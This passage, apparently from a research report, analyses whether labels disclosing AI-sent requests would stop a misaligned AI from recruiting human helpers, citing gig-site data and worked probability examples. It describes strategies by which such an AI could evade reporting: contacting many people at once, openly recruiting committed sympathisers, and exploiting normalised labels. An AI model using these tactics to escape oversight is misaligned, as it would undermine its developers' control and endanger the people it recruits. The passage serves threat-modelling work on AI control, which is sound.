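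By Carlsmith's reasoning about trade-offs, an AI that would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from succeeding should try only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. It would therefore look for a helper in the table's first situation but not in its last. A label might then discourage the AI from making an attempt, even if the label couldn't have made that attempt fail. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon would have less to lose and might try anyway.

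The model is too optimistic in several ways. A report doesn't stop anything until someone reads it, believes it and can act on it. If only one report in ten led to effective action, the AI's chance in the last situation would rise from 29 to 80 percent. Software can also send requests faster than moderators can read complaints, so an AI that contacts everyone at once may find a helper before the first report arrives. The most active software-connected account in Mehta and Deshkumar's data posted 20 offers, typically 28 seconds apart.

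Honest agents also make reports harder to use. Suppose people receive a million labelled requests, 100 of them from misaligned AIs, and report 5 percent of all requests simply because of the label. Investigators would receive 50,000 reports, five of them about a misaligned AI. They would need people to report something more specific than the label, such as an odd purpose or a demand for secrecy. A requirement to name the customer would help, since investigators could ask that person whether they had sent the agent.

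Nobody appears to have measured how often people report suspicious requests from AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar recorded how many people viewed, liked and applied for each offer, but not how many complained. One offer sought help with one-time login codes, which both researchers classed as an attempt to get around account security. It drew 79 applications and was still on the site when they collected their data, so either nobody had reported it or the site hadn't acted on a report. But their data left out any offers the site had already removed, so it can't be used to judge how well reporting worked overall.

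Evidence from other settings is mixed on whether people act on their suspicions. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, someone publicly challenged the agent's code, but most of the Harvard students who mentioned a bomb still helped the robot. People doing odd jobs are probably more like the students, particularly if reporting a suspicion would cost them their fee.

### People who want to help an AI

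A label may also attract helpers. Some people might help because they are curious, agree with the AI's aims, or feel attached to the AI, as users of companion chatbots sometimes do. The promise Karnofsky describes, of better treatment under AI rule, works only on people who know that an AI is making it. An AI that wants committed allies therefore has a reason to tell them what it is.

A small number of such people could offset part of the drop in acceptance caused by disclosure. If a label cut acceptance from 10 to 2.03 percent but brought in one extra person in every 100, the rate would be 3.03 percent, and the chance of finding a helper among 50 people would rise from 64 to 79 percent. A committed ally is also more useful than a courier who accepts one job, because the ally is less likely to report the AI or give up early, and could pass on its requests without a label.

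Recruiting openly has its own risks, because police officers and journalists can pretend to be sympathisers. We also have little evidence of how many real sympathisers exist. The RentAHuman offer whose author claimed to need a body didn't attract many applicants. Admirers of AI may be much less willing to help once a request is plainly harmful.

Disclosure laws could eventually make requests from AIs seem ordinary. If honest agents label every request and nearly all of them pay as promised, workers will learn that the label is no reason to refuse a request, let alone report it. A misaligned AI could then label its requests truthfully and still find help. If workers accepted 8 percent of its requests and reported one in 1,000, it would find a helper before anyone reported it about 99 times in 100.
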